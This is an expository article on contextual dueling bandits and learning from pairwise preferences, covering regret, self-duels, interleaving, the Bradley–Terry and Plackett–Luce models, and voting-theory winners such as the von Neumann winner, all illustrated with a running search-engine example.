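# Learning from Preferences as a Contextual Bandit Problem

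## What changes when a contextual bandit gets comparisons instead of rewards?

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated decisions. In each round, a learner observes information about the situation, picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward for that option alone. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler finds out what each machine pays only by playing it. Common applications are choosing an advertisement for a web page or a treatment for a patient. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and finds out only which one someone preferred, without receiving a numerical reward. Search-engine researchers introduced dueling bandits in 2009. Developers of language models collect the same kind of feedback when they ask people which of two responses is better.

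### The version with rewards

Suppose a search engine handles two queries, "election results" and "how to prune roses". Each query is a context x, which is what the learner sees before acting. The engine's actions, written a, are three ways to order its pages: newest first, most visited first, or closest text match first. The reward is 1 if the user finds what they wanted and 0 if not. The average rewards r(x, a), invented for this example and unknown to the engine, are as follows.

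| Query | Newest | Most visited | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| election results | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| how to prune roses | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every context. The policy class Π is the set of policies the learner may choose from. With two queries and three orderings, there are nine policies (more if a policy may randomise). If both queries arrive equally often, the best of the nine shows the newest pages for elections and the closest match for roses, and succeeds 75% of the time. If the engineers require the same ordering for every query, Π shrinks to three policies. The best of these is "most visited", which succeeds 55% of the time, although it isn't the best ordering for either query.

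Regret is the learner's total shortfall against such a benchmark over T rounds. Showing the most visited pages for an election query adds 0.2 to the regret against the best of the nine policies, because a reward of 0.8 was available. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines regret relative to the best policy in a given class, which keeps the problem tractable without assumptions about the average rewards. The resulting bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so the class can be very large.

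If we instead run a separate bandit for each query, regret grows roughly as √(|X|·A·T), according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), where |X| is the number of contexts, A the number of actions and T the number of rounds. This approach is little help to a search engine that sees most queries once. If a class F of candidate reward functions contains the true one (an assumption called realizability), the achievable rate is √(A·T·log|F|), which does not depend on the number of contexts.

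In a contextual bandit, unlike in full reinforcement learning, the action does not affect the next context. A chess move changes the position the player faces next, but a bad answer about roses does not change what the next user types. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this as a distribution over contexts that does not depend on the previous context or the action, though the reward still depends on both context and action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* lets contexts arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, and measures the learner only on how well it acted given that sequence. A user who gets poor results may rephrase the query, but the bandit model treats the rephrased query as one more context and does not credit or blame the learner for it.

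### One round of dueling

The dueling protocol changes the later steps of each round:

1. A context x arrives, and the learner sees it.
2. The learner chooses two actions, a and b.
3. The learner sees which of them won, and nothing else.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) describes the hidden part of each round with a preference matrix P. If p(a≻b|x) is the chance that a beats b in context x, then P(a,b) = 2p(a≻b|x) − 1. This entry runs from −1 (a always loses) through 0 (a tie) to 1 (a always wins), and P(b,a) = −P(a,b). In every round a context and a matrix are drawn together, and the learner sees only the context. Two rounds with the same context can therefore have different matrices, which allows for users who type the same query but want different things.

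A simple rule turns the success rates above into duels. Let each ordering succeed or fail independently at its own rate, let a success beat a failure, and toss a coin if both do the same. As Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015), in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*, point out, the probability that a beats b is then (1 + r(x,a) − r(x,b))/2. For the election query, newest beats most visited with probability 0.6 and closest match with probability 0.75, and most visited beats closest match with probability 0.65. (Most of the literature uses a different rule, the Bradley–Terry model, which passes the difference between two hidden scores through an S-shaped curve.)

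Dudík and colleagues call this feedback partial and relative. It is partial because a duel between newest and most visited doesn't test closest match. Reward feedback is partial too, since the learner sees the reward of only one of the three actions. But as actions are added, the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of average rewards to estimate. Twenty actions have 20 average rewards and 190 distinct pairs.

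The feedback is relative, meaning it carries no information about absolute quality. In the table, the best, middle and worst orderings for the rose query have success rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, each 0.1 lower than for the election query. The gaps between orderings are the same for both queries, so the duels have the same probabilities, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.65. A record of successes would eventually show that the engine serves gardeners worse, but this can't be detected from the winners alone, however long the engine runs.

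| | Reward bandit | Dueling bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting, the learner sees | the context x | the context x |
| It chooses | one action a | two actions a and b, possibly the same one |
| Afterwards it sees | a noisy reward for a | the winner |
| It never sees | rewards of the other actions | any reward, or the result of any other pair |
| Regret in one round | r(x,a\*) − r(x,a) | ½[P(a\*,a) + P(a\*,b)] |
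| Example, election query | most visited costs 0.2 | most visited against closest match costs 0.35 |

Here a\* is the action that the benchmark policy takes in context x. Dudík and colleagues count both duelled actions because the user is exposed to both, and other papers scale the same idea differently. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, defines strong regret as the sum of two margins, where each margin is the probability that the best action beats one of the duelled actions, minus one half. In the example the margins are 0.10 and 0.25, so strong regret is again 0.35. The paper's weak regret counts only the margin over the better of the pair, 0.10. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), averages the two margins, which gives 0.175, and reserves "strong" for the larger one, 0.25. Such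 constants do not change how regret grows with T, but they matter when comparing numbers across papers. All these definitions also assume that a best action a\* exists, which may not be true when preferences are cyclic.

A learner can get both rewards and comparisons. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner without contexts that in every round plays one action for a reward and one pair of actions for a duel. To link the two kinds of feedback, the paper assumes only that in any pair, the action with the higher average reward wins more than half of the duels.

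### Playing the favourite against itself

The table allows a and b to be the same action, which creates a difficulty that reward bandits do not have. Gajane and colleagues show this by writing what the learner earns and what it observes as functions of the same two hidden rewards. In an ordinary bandit, the learner earns and observes the reward of its action. In a duel, it earns the average of two rewards but observes only a function of their difference, such as its sign. If the learner chooses the best action for both a and b, it earns the highest possible average, but the difference is zero whatever the rewards are, so it learns nothing about them.

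Suppose that after some unlucky early duels the engine favours "most visited" for election queries. If it now pairs that ordering with itself, it loses 0.2 in expected success on every such query, and no outcome can reveal the mistake, because any action has an even chance against itself. An engine with reward feedback would keep collecting data about its favourite. If it believed the success rate was 85%, a few hundred users would bring the estimate down to 60%. Reward bandits also have to explore, because data on the favourite can show that it is overrated but not that a rival is underrated. But they learn something from every round of exploitation. Gajane and colleagues call the need to give up information when confident a "structural bias toward exploitation", which is absent from classical bandits.

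How much this conflict matters depends on how the learner is evaluated. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that if only the final recommendation counts, every comparison is penalised equally and comparing an action with itself wastes a query. Under weak regret, the learner can keep its favourite in one position and try challengers in the other, incurring no regret whenever the favourite is the best action. The conflict matters when both actions count, as they do if the user's experience mixes the two.

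Interleaved Filter, an algorithm by Yue and colleagues, separates exploration from exploitation. It keeps one candidate action and compares it with each remaining rival in turn. It discards a rival once the candidate is ahead with enough confidence, and replaces the candidate if a rival gets ahead by the same standard. When one action is left, the algorithm plays it against itself for the remaining rounds. The confidence level is set so that this last action is wrong with probability at most 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds. A wrong choice adds regret at most proportional to T, so the expected regret from this mistake is at most a constant. Setting the confidence level this way requires knowing T in advance.

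The algorithm of Gajane and colleagues draws both actions independently from one probability distribution, without such a switch, so self-duels become more common as the learner grows confident. With 90% of the probability on one action, at least 81% of rounds are self-duels. The distribution includes a small uniform component, which gives every action some chance of being drawn. For K actions and T rounds, the regret is of order √(K·ln K·T), the same as for the classical reward algorithm it builds on, so the loss of information in self-duels need not slow learning by more than a constant factor.

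Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both actions together by maximising the sum of their estimated scores plus a bonus for uncertainty about how much their true scores differ. The bonus is zero when the two actions are identical, so the rule tends to avoid self-duels until the data have settled the uncertain comparisons. Observing rewards as well as duels can remove the conflict between exploring and keeping regret low. Wang and colleagues show that if only duels count towards regret, the learner can explore through the rewards while keeping its duels on the apparent best action, and total regret stays below a constant however large T becomes.

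Some applications rule out self-duels, such as an assistant that must offer a user two different answers. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutor that picks two of six teaching styles for every question. Even a policy that knew each student's tastes would have to show the second-best answer next to the best one. In the search example, if regret is summed over both orderings as in their paper, this adds 0.2 per query, or 200 after a thousand queries. Regret then grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does, so checking whether it grows more slowly than T is no longer a useful test of success. Puech and colleagues therefore subtract this unavoidable regret before they score a method. In tests on students and topics held out from development, with language models playing the students, their method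 had 44–48% less remaining regret than choosing pairs at random.

### From interleaved search results to contextual duels

Dueling bandits came out of an attempt to learn from clicks. Yue and Joachims (2009) note in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* that users tend to click on higher results whether or not they are relevant, which makes clicks unreliable as rewards. They build on interleaving, for which they cite Radlinski and colleagues (2008). The search engine mixes two rankings into a single list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the page. For the query "election results", it might alternate between the newest pages and the most visited ones. If most of the user's clicks fall on pages from one ranking, that ranking wins the duel. Because both rankings get similar positions on the screen, the tendency to click near the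 top gives neither much of an advantage.

Yue and Joachims turned this test into a learning algorithm. It keeps a current ranking function, defined by a list of weights, and for each query compares it with a copy whose weights are shifted slightly in a random direction. If the copy wins, the algorithm moves the current weights a small step towards it. Their regret bound, of order T^(3/4), requires the hidden utility to be smooth and have a single peak. In the same year, Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims studied the case of K options. Their standard example is a search system newly installed on a company's intranet, which must learn which of its K built-in ranking functions suits the customer. Regret there is of order (K/ε)·log T, where the best option beats the runner-up with probability 1/2 + ε.

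In contextual bandit terms, a ranking function is a policy because it maps each query to a ranking. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues made the context explicit and allowed any finite policy class, without assuming that a hidden utility underlies the preferences. The older algorithms could treat each policy as an action, but their regret would then grow at least in proportion to the number of policies. The regret bounds of Dudík and colleagues depend on the logarithm of that number, which is about 14 for a million policies.

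Interleaving is still in use. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) examined it with data from two major commercial search engines and a retrieval system for scientific literature. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compared it with 29 A/B tests, in which separate groups of users see separate rankings. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, so the winner of a duel is a good but imperfect guide to what the operator cares about. When a ranker optimised the set of listings as a whole, interleaving showed a significant loss but the A/B test showed no change in bookings, presumably because mixing two lists breaks up the set.

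### Pairs, best-of-K choices and rankings

A duel yields one preference between two actions. A system can also show K actions and ask for the favourite or a full ranking. In the running example, choosing the best of the three orderings places the winner above the other two but leaves those two unordered, while a full ranking orders all three pairs. In general, a best-of-K choice implies K − 1 pairwise preferences and a full ranking implies K(K − 1)/2, or 5 and 15 for six actions. These preferences all come from one judgment by one person, so a learner that treats the 15 as independent duels will be overconfident. *Dueling Bandits* (2022) extends the protocol from two actions per round to a larger number m. When m = 2, a learner that submits a single action is playing the self-duel.

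The word "ranking" has two meanings here. First, an action may itself be a ranking, as in web search, where each of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten pages is one action. After a duel between two of these orders, the learner sees only which order won, not how the ten pages compare with one another. Second, ranking feedback is a person's ordering of several actions from best to worst, such as four result lists or four answers from an assistant.

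## How can a hidden score explain comparisons and rankings?

Most models of duels and rankings assume that every action has a score in each context. The learner never sees the scores, but people tend to choose higher-scoring actions, so a long record of choices reveals how the scores differ. One set of scores can account for duels, best-of-K choices and full rankings.

### The Bradley–Terry model

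The Bradley–Terry model turns two hidden scores into a preference probability:

p(a≻b|x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

r(x,a) is the hidden score of action a in context x, which many papers call a latent reward or utility. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero, so two actions with equal scores are equally likely to win. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. In an equivalent form, each action has a positive strength e^r and wins with a probability equal to its share of the pair's total strength.

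Suppose the three orderings for the query "election results" have hidden scores of 2 (newest), 1 (most visited) and 0 (closest match). These invented scores replace the success rates used earlier. Newest beats most visited with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and most visited beats closest match with the same probability. Newest beats closest match with probability σ(2) = 0.881. Each point of difference multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.72, but adds less to the probability than the point before. The first point adds 23 percentage points, the second adds 15 and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

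### Fitting scores to duels

To estimate the scores, we ask which ones would have made the observed winners most probable. Let the data consist of n duels, where w_i is the winner and l_i the loser in context x_i. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

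L(r) = Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, w_i) − r(x_i, l_i)).

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the score function in the class with the largest L(r). For a single pair, suppose newest wins 73 of 100 duels against most visited, and let d be the difference in their scores. Then L = 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d). The derivative is 73 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.73. The estimate is d = log(73/27) = 0.99, close to the true difference of 1. With more actions, each with its own score, the best fit also makes each action's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

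The best-fitting score difference is not always finite. If newest had won all 100 duels, the derivative would be 100 − 100σ(d), which is positive for every d, so a larger difference would always fit better. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford, which shows that finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, for every way of dividing the actions into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. When the data fail this condition, statisticians add a penalty on large scores, use a Bayesian prior, or limit the range of scores.

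A search engine that sees most queries only once cannot estimate separate scores for each query. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the score is a weighted sum of d known features, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a). One feature might measure how recent the top page is when the query is about news. The outcome of a duel then depends on θ·(φ(x,a) − φ(x,b)), so a duel on any query helps to estimate the same d weights. Estimating them is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between features. Zhu and colleagues note that, for a language model, φ is usually the pre-trained network with its last layer removed.

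### The offset that duels cannot reveal

The Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If we add 10 to every score for the election query, the scores become 12, 11 and 10, and the duel probabilities remain 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. We could add a different number to every score for the rose query, and its probabilities would not change either. In general, r(x,a) and r(x,a) + c(x) give the same probabilities for any function c of the context. Duels therefore identify the scores only up to an offset for each context.

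Adding the same number to all the scores for a query does not change their order, so a learner that knows the scores up to an offset for each query knows the best action and the best ordering. As with the success rates earlier, the learner can't compare scores between queries, which matters for trade-offs across contexts.

Researchers often fix the offset shared by all scores in a comparison by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or setting one action's score to zero. In the linear model, such an offset can come from a feature of the query alone, such as its length. This feature has the same value for both actions, so it cancels in φ(x,a) − φ(x,b) and the data cannot determine its weight.

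The spread of the scores does affect the probabilities. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises newest's chance against most visited from 0.731 to 0.881. But the spread is meaningful only relative to the randomness in people's choices. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) divides the scores by a temperature τ, which sets how noisy the choices are. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 with τ = 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 with τ = 1. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets τ to 1.

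### Why nearly certain duels say little about the size of a difference

An action that scores 5 points above another wins 99.3% of their duels, and one that scores 6 points above wins 99.8%. In both cases, the most likely result of 100 duels is that the higher-scoring action wins them all, so it is hard to tell the two differences apart from the record. Differences of 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, because the expected numbers of wins are 50 and 73.

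The slope of the curve, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), measures this effect. It equals one duel's Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number. After n duels between the same two actions, the standard error of their estimated difference is about √(1/(n·σ′)). The table lists how many duels bring the standard error down to half a point under this approximation.

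| Score difference | Chance that the higher score wins | 1/σ′ | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | about 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 | about 88,000 |

The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible score differences. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest difference is 2 and κ is about 9.5. If they lie between −5 and 5, the largest difference is 10 and κ is above 22,000. For scores between −S and S, as Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out, κ grows roughly as e^(2S). They list several algorithms for linear scores whose regret bounds are of order κ·d·√T, so widening the range of scores from ±1 to ±5 makes such a bound more than 2,000 times larger. (More recent algorithms remove κ from the main term.)

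A large κ makes it hard to measure how much better one action is than another, but the learner can still tell which is better from a few duels. An action that is 5 points better wins ten duels in a row 94% of the time, while an equally good one does so about 0.1% of the time. The learner can also measure a large difference with fewer duels by comparing actions whose scores are closer together. Suppose two actions are 10 points apart, with nine others spaced one point apart between them. About 200 duels between each pair of neighbours, or 2,000 in total, estimate the 10-point difference as precisely as 88,000 duels between the two directly.

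### Rankings as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It describes a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all K actions, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, an action's chance is its share of the total strength still available:

p(a₁≻a₂≻…≻a_K|x) = Π_{j=1}^{K−1} e^r(x,a_j) / (e^r(x,a_j) + … + e^r(x,a_K)).

If newest, most visited and closest match have scores of 2, 1 and 0, newest comes first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1) = 0.665. Most visited then beats closest match with probability 0.731, so the full ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With only two actions, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Adding the same offset to every score again changes nothing, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

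The odds of choosing one action over another do not depend on which other actions are available. Fang and colleagues call this property Luce's choice axiom and note that critics consider it too restrictive. If the engine offers only newest and most visited, people choose most visited 26.9% of the time. If the engine adds a copy of newest with the same score and a trivial change in layout, the model predicts that most visited falls to 15.5%, but a person who regards the copies as one option would still choose it 26.9% of the time. This kind of error affects best-of-K choices and rankings, but it cannot arise in a single duel.

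In repeated tasks, it also matters which scores a ranking reflects. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* distinguishes ranking actions by their current utility from ranking them by their average utility so far. For example, a diner might rank restaurants by the quality of tonight's meals or by the average quality of all the meals eaten there.

### What splitting a ranking into pairs loses

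Many systems break a ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model as if each pair were a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, did this with people's rankings of its answers. In the table, N (newest) has a score of 2, V (most visited) has a score of 1, and C (closest match) has a score of 0.

| Outcome | Plackett–Luce | Three independent duels |
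|---|---|---|
| N, V, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| V, N, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| N, C, V | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, N, V | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| V, C, N | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, V, N | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| A cycle | 0 | 0.127 |

Independent duels would produce a cycle 12.7% of the time, such as N beating V, V beating C and C beating N. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, because two of its pairs often determine the third. Each pair taken alone still has the right probability. For example, newest comes before most visited in three of the six possible rankings, whose Plackett–Luce probabilities add up to 0.731. Splitting rankings into pairs therefore does not bias the scores in large samples, but it gives some of the evidence the wrong weight.

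When all the actions have equal scores, the Fisher information, summed over the scores, is 1/2 for a duel and 1 − 1/K for a choice of the best of K actions. A full ranking is a series of such choices, first from all K actions, then from the remaining K − 1, and so on down to 2. For six actions, the total is 5/6 + 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 3.55, the same as about seven duels spread evenly over the pairs. Counting the ranking as 15 duels, one for each pair, therefore overstates the evidence by about a factor of two.

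Zhu and colleagues compare two estimators for such data. One maximises the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, while the other splits each ranking into pairs. They prove that both converge to the true weights if the scores are linear and people's rankings follow Plackett–Luce. Both errors shrink in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings, when measured along the feature differences that occur in the data. (A small error in this sense does not guarantee a good policy where the data are thin, and the paper's remedy is a pessimistic estimate.)

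For large samples, the full-likelihood estimator has the smaller variance. The paper's finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood because it contains an extra factor of K², which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof. They ran simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine actions, and 10 to 500 samples. As the number of samples grew, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine actions. These results assume that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce. The pair-splitting estimator converges to the right scores whenever each pair follows Bradley–Terry, even if the rankings as a whole do not follow Plackett–Luce.

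*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) studies a contextual learner that chooses which actions a person will rank. Lee and colleagues prove that if the person ranks K actions in each of T rounds, the final policy's expected shortfall in score is at most of order d/√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Going from two actions to eight therefore halves the bound, whereas guarantees in earlier work on ranking feedback worsened with longer rankings, by factors of K² or K³. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than order d/(K√T), which leaves a gap of a factor of √K between the two bounds.

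In Lee and colleagues' experiments, splitting rankings into pairs worked better than using the full likelihood. This is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who compare exact maximisers on randomly drawn data. Lee and colleagues instead update a running estimate in small steps and also use the chosen loss to decide which actions to show next. Splitting reduces the computation needed for that decision because the algorithm doesn't have to average over the possible rankings, but each update of the weights takes more computation.

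### Best-of-K choices

Asking only for the favourite of a larger set helps much less. In the calculation with equal scores, the best of six gives as much information as 1.7 duels, and no set gives more than two duels' worth. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a learner without contexts that must find a nearly best action among n. The learner needs on the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) rounds, where ε is the tolerated error and δ the chance of failure. This number does not depend on how many actions the person chooses from in each round.

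*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same for ranking all n actions. If people instead list their top m in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of about m. *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (2026) studies a setting, also without contexts, in which the learner receives both a Plackett–Luce winner and the total reward of the set.

Rankings can also show that people disagree. Suppose half of the users rank the orderings N, V, C and the other half rank them C, V, N. When a randomly chosen user compares any two, each is equally likely to win, as it would be if every user ranked at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because V always comes second in the divided population but only a third of the time in the random one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that if annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot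 identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more options are necessary. Fang and colleagues describe an exception. With exactly two groups, each following Bradley–Terry, and at least five options compared in all pairs, the pairwise probabilities almost always determine both groups' scores.

### What transitivity rules out

Bradley–Terry is one of the linear stochastic transitivity models. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, write these models as p(a≻b|x) = F(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where F is a symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1. In their contextual version, the scores are linear in the features. They explain that F arises because a person perceives each score with a random error and picks the action that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a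 longer tail on one side, F is the Bradley–Terry curve. If they follow a normal distribution, F gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which a score difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.760.

The success-or-failure rule from the earlier search example also belongs to the family, with F(z) = (1 + z)/2. Its probabilities of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.75 are close to Bradley–Terry but do not fit it exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of the first two probabilities must sum to the log-odds of the third, which would give 0.736 for newest against closest match, not 0.75.

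All of these models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats or ties b, and b beats or ties c, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. This rules out cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. It also rules out some preferences that have a clear order. If a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, then a must beat c at least 90% of the time, so none of these models allows 70%. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction by counting free parameters. Twenty actions have 190 pairwise probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only 19 free scores once we fix the offset.

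### How well the model fits people

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for Bradley–Terry, which adds up the log-odds of each action beating the next around a loop. Exact scores exist only if the sum is zero for every loop. In the earlier search example, the sum is 0.41 + 0.62 − 1.10 = −0.07. Statisticians have also developed formal tests, including those in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), and Fang and colleagues cite tests of strong stochastic transitivity from 2025. The loop test cannot be applied to individual prompts if a dataset has only one pair of answers for each, because a single pair contains no loops.

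Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, offer a way to check whether the Bradley–Terry model fits, based on how the data were produced. If the winning and losing answers to a given prompt are drawn independently from separate sources, the model fits exactly. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. If someone instead writes the winning answer by editing the losing one, the two are not independent and the model may be wrong.

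They also trained scoring models on four real preference datasets, and these models predicted the winners in a common test set with 74% to 82% accuracy. This is weak evidence about how well Bradley–Terry fits people, because another scoring model had labelled the test set and because a model can pick the right winner while getting the probability wrong. Even a perfect fit would not show that the scores measure what people value on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

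Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, maximum likelihood makes the predicted probabilities as close to the true ones, on average, as the model allows, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. More data cannot remove the error that comes from using the wrong model. In a simulation with 131,072 duels, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when Bradley–Terry was correct and 6.6 when it was not.

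In the earlier search example, the compromise keeps the actions in the correct order and barely changes the probabilities. With equal numbers of duels for each pair, the fit gives 0.605, 0.655 and 0.745 instead of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.75. But suppose newest beats most visited 51% of the time and closest match 60% of the time, while most visited beats closest match 95% of the time. Newest wins most of its duels against each of the other two, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives most visited the highest score because it has the most wins in total. The fit also predicts that most visited will beat newest 62% of the time.

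## Which policy is best when no hidden score exists?

If every action has a hidden score, the best policy is the one with the highest average score. Without scores, the natural substitute is a policy that wins most of its duels against every other policy. Such a policy may not exist, because policy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

### A cycle made of sensible parts

Suppose a search engine receives three equally common queries and can show one of three orderings, A, B or C. For each query, users agree on which of any two orderings is better, and the better one always wins the duel.

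| Query | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The policy "always A" beats "always B" on queries 1 and 3 but loses on query 2, so it wins two-thirds of their duels. "Always B" beats "always C" with the same probability, and "always C" beats "always A". The three policies form a cycle even though the preferences for each query are consistent.

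A policy that can choose separately for each query avoids the cycle by showing A for query 1, B for query 2 and C for query 3. It ties with "always A" on query 1 and wins on the other two, so its chance of beating "always A" is 5/6. Three queries and three orderings allow 27 policies, and this one beats the other 26. The cycle therefore comes from restricting the class to three policies, none of which shows the favourite for every query. A realistic class can have the same defect, since even millions of small decision trees may not include one that picks the favourite in every context.

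Such cycles can occur even when every context has hidden scores. Suppose the best, middle and worst orderings for each query have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and duels follow the Bradley–Terry model. "Always A" then beats "always B" with probability 0.731 on two queries and 0.119 on the third, or 0.527 on average, and the cycle remains. All three policies nevertheless have an average score of 1. The duels and the average scores disagree because the Bradley–Terry curve is S-shaped, so a two-point loss lowers the average winning probability by less than two one-point wins raise it. Under the success-or-failure rule, where the winning probability rises linearly with the score difference, the policies would tie.

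Even with a single context, policies can beat each other in a cycle if they choose answers at random. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old puzzle about dice to show this. Nine answers are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the better answer always wins. The first policy picks at random from answers 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Always giving answer 9 would beat all three, but that policy is not in the class.

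Restricting the class of policies can also mean that the policy with the highest average score isn't the most likely to win. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and every policy must give the first answer twice as often as the second. A policy that gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third answer averages only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of duels against the first policy.

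### Cycles within one context

Now suppose the three rankings belong to three equally large groups of users who all type the same query. A randomly chosen user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The population's preferences therefore form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each user's own preferences are consistent.

A larger policy class does not help here, because the engine receives the same context for every user. Whichever ordering it shows, two-thirds of users would prefer a particular alternative. If the engine could identify a user's group, the group would become part of the context, and the engine could show each user their favourite ordering. Whether a cycle lies between contexts or within one therefore depends partly on what the learner can observe.

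A single person might also have cyclic preferences, though Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated this, citing 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Cycles matter either way, because disagreement between people whose own preferences are consistent can produce them.

### Four kinds of winner

Researchers have borrowed several definitions of "best" from voting theory. The table applies four of them to two sets of invented preferences. The ordered example is the earlier case that Bradley–Terry could not fit, with the orderings renamed. In it, A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. In the cyclic example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time.

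| Winner | Definition | Ordered example | Cyclic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | beats every other action with probability above 1/2 | A | none |
| Copeland | beats the largest number of other actions | A | A, B and C tie |
| Borda | has the highest average chance of winning against the other actions | B | C |
| von Neumann | a random choice that beats or ties every action | always A | A 2/7, B 4/7, C 1/7 |

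A Condorcet winner is an obvious choice when there is one. The Copeland winner is then the same, but the Borda winner may differ. In the ordered example, A beats B head to head, but B is the Borda winner because it beats C by a much wider margin than A does. B wins 72% of its duels on average, and A wins only 55.5%. The Bradley–Terry fit gave B the highest score for the same reason.

Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner to machine learning. It is a list of probabilities w(a), one for each action, such that

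Σ_a w(a)·P(a,b) ≥ 0 for every action b,

where P is the preference matrix, whose entries are positive for a likely win and negative for a likely loss. If we draw an action from w and duel it against any fixed b, we win at least half the time.

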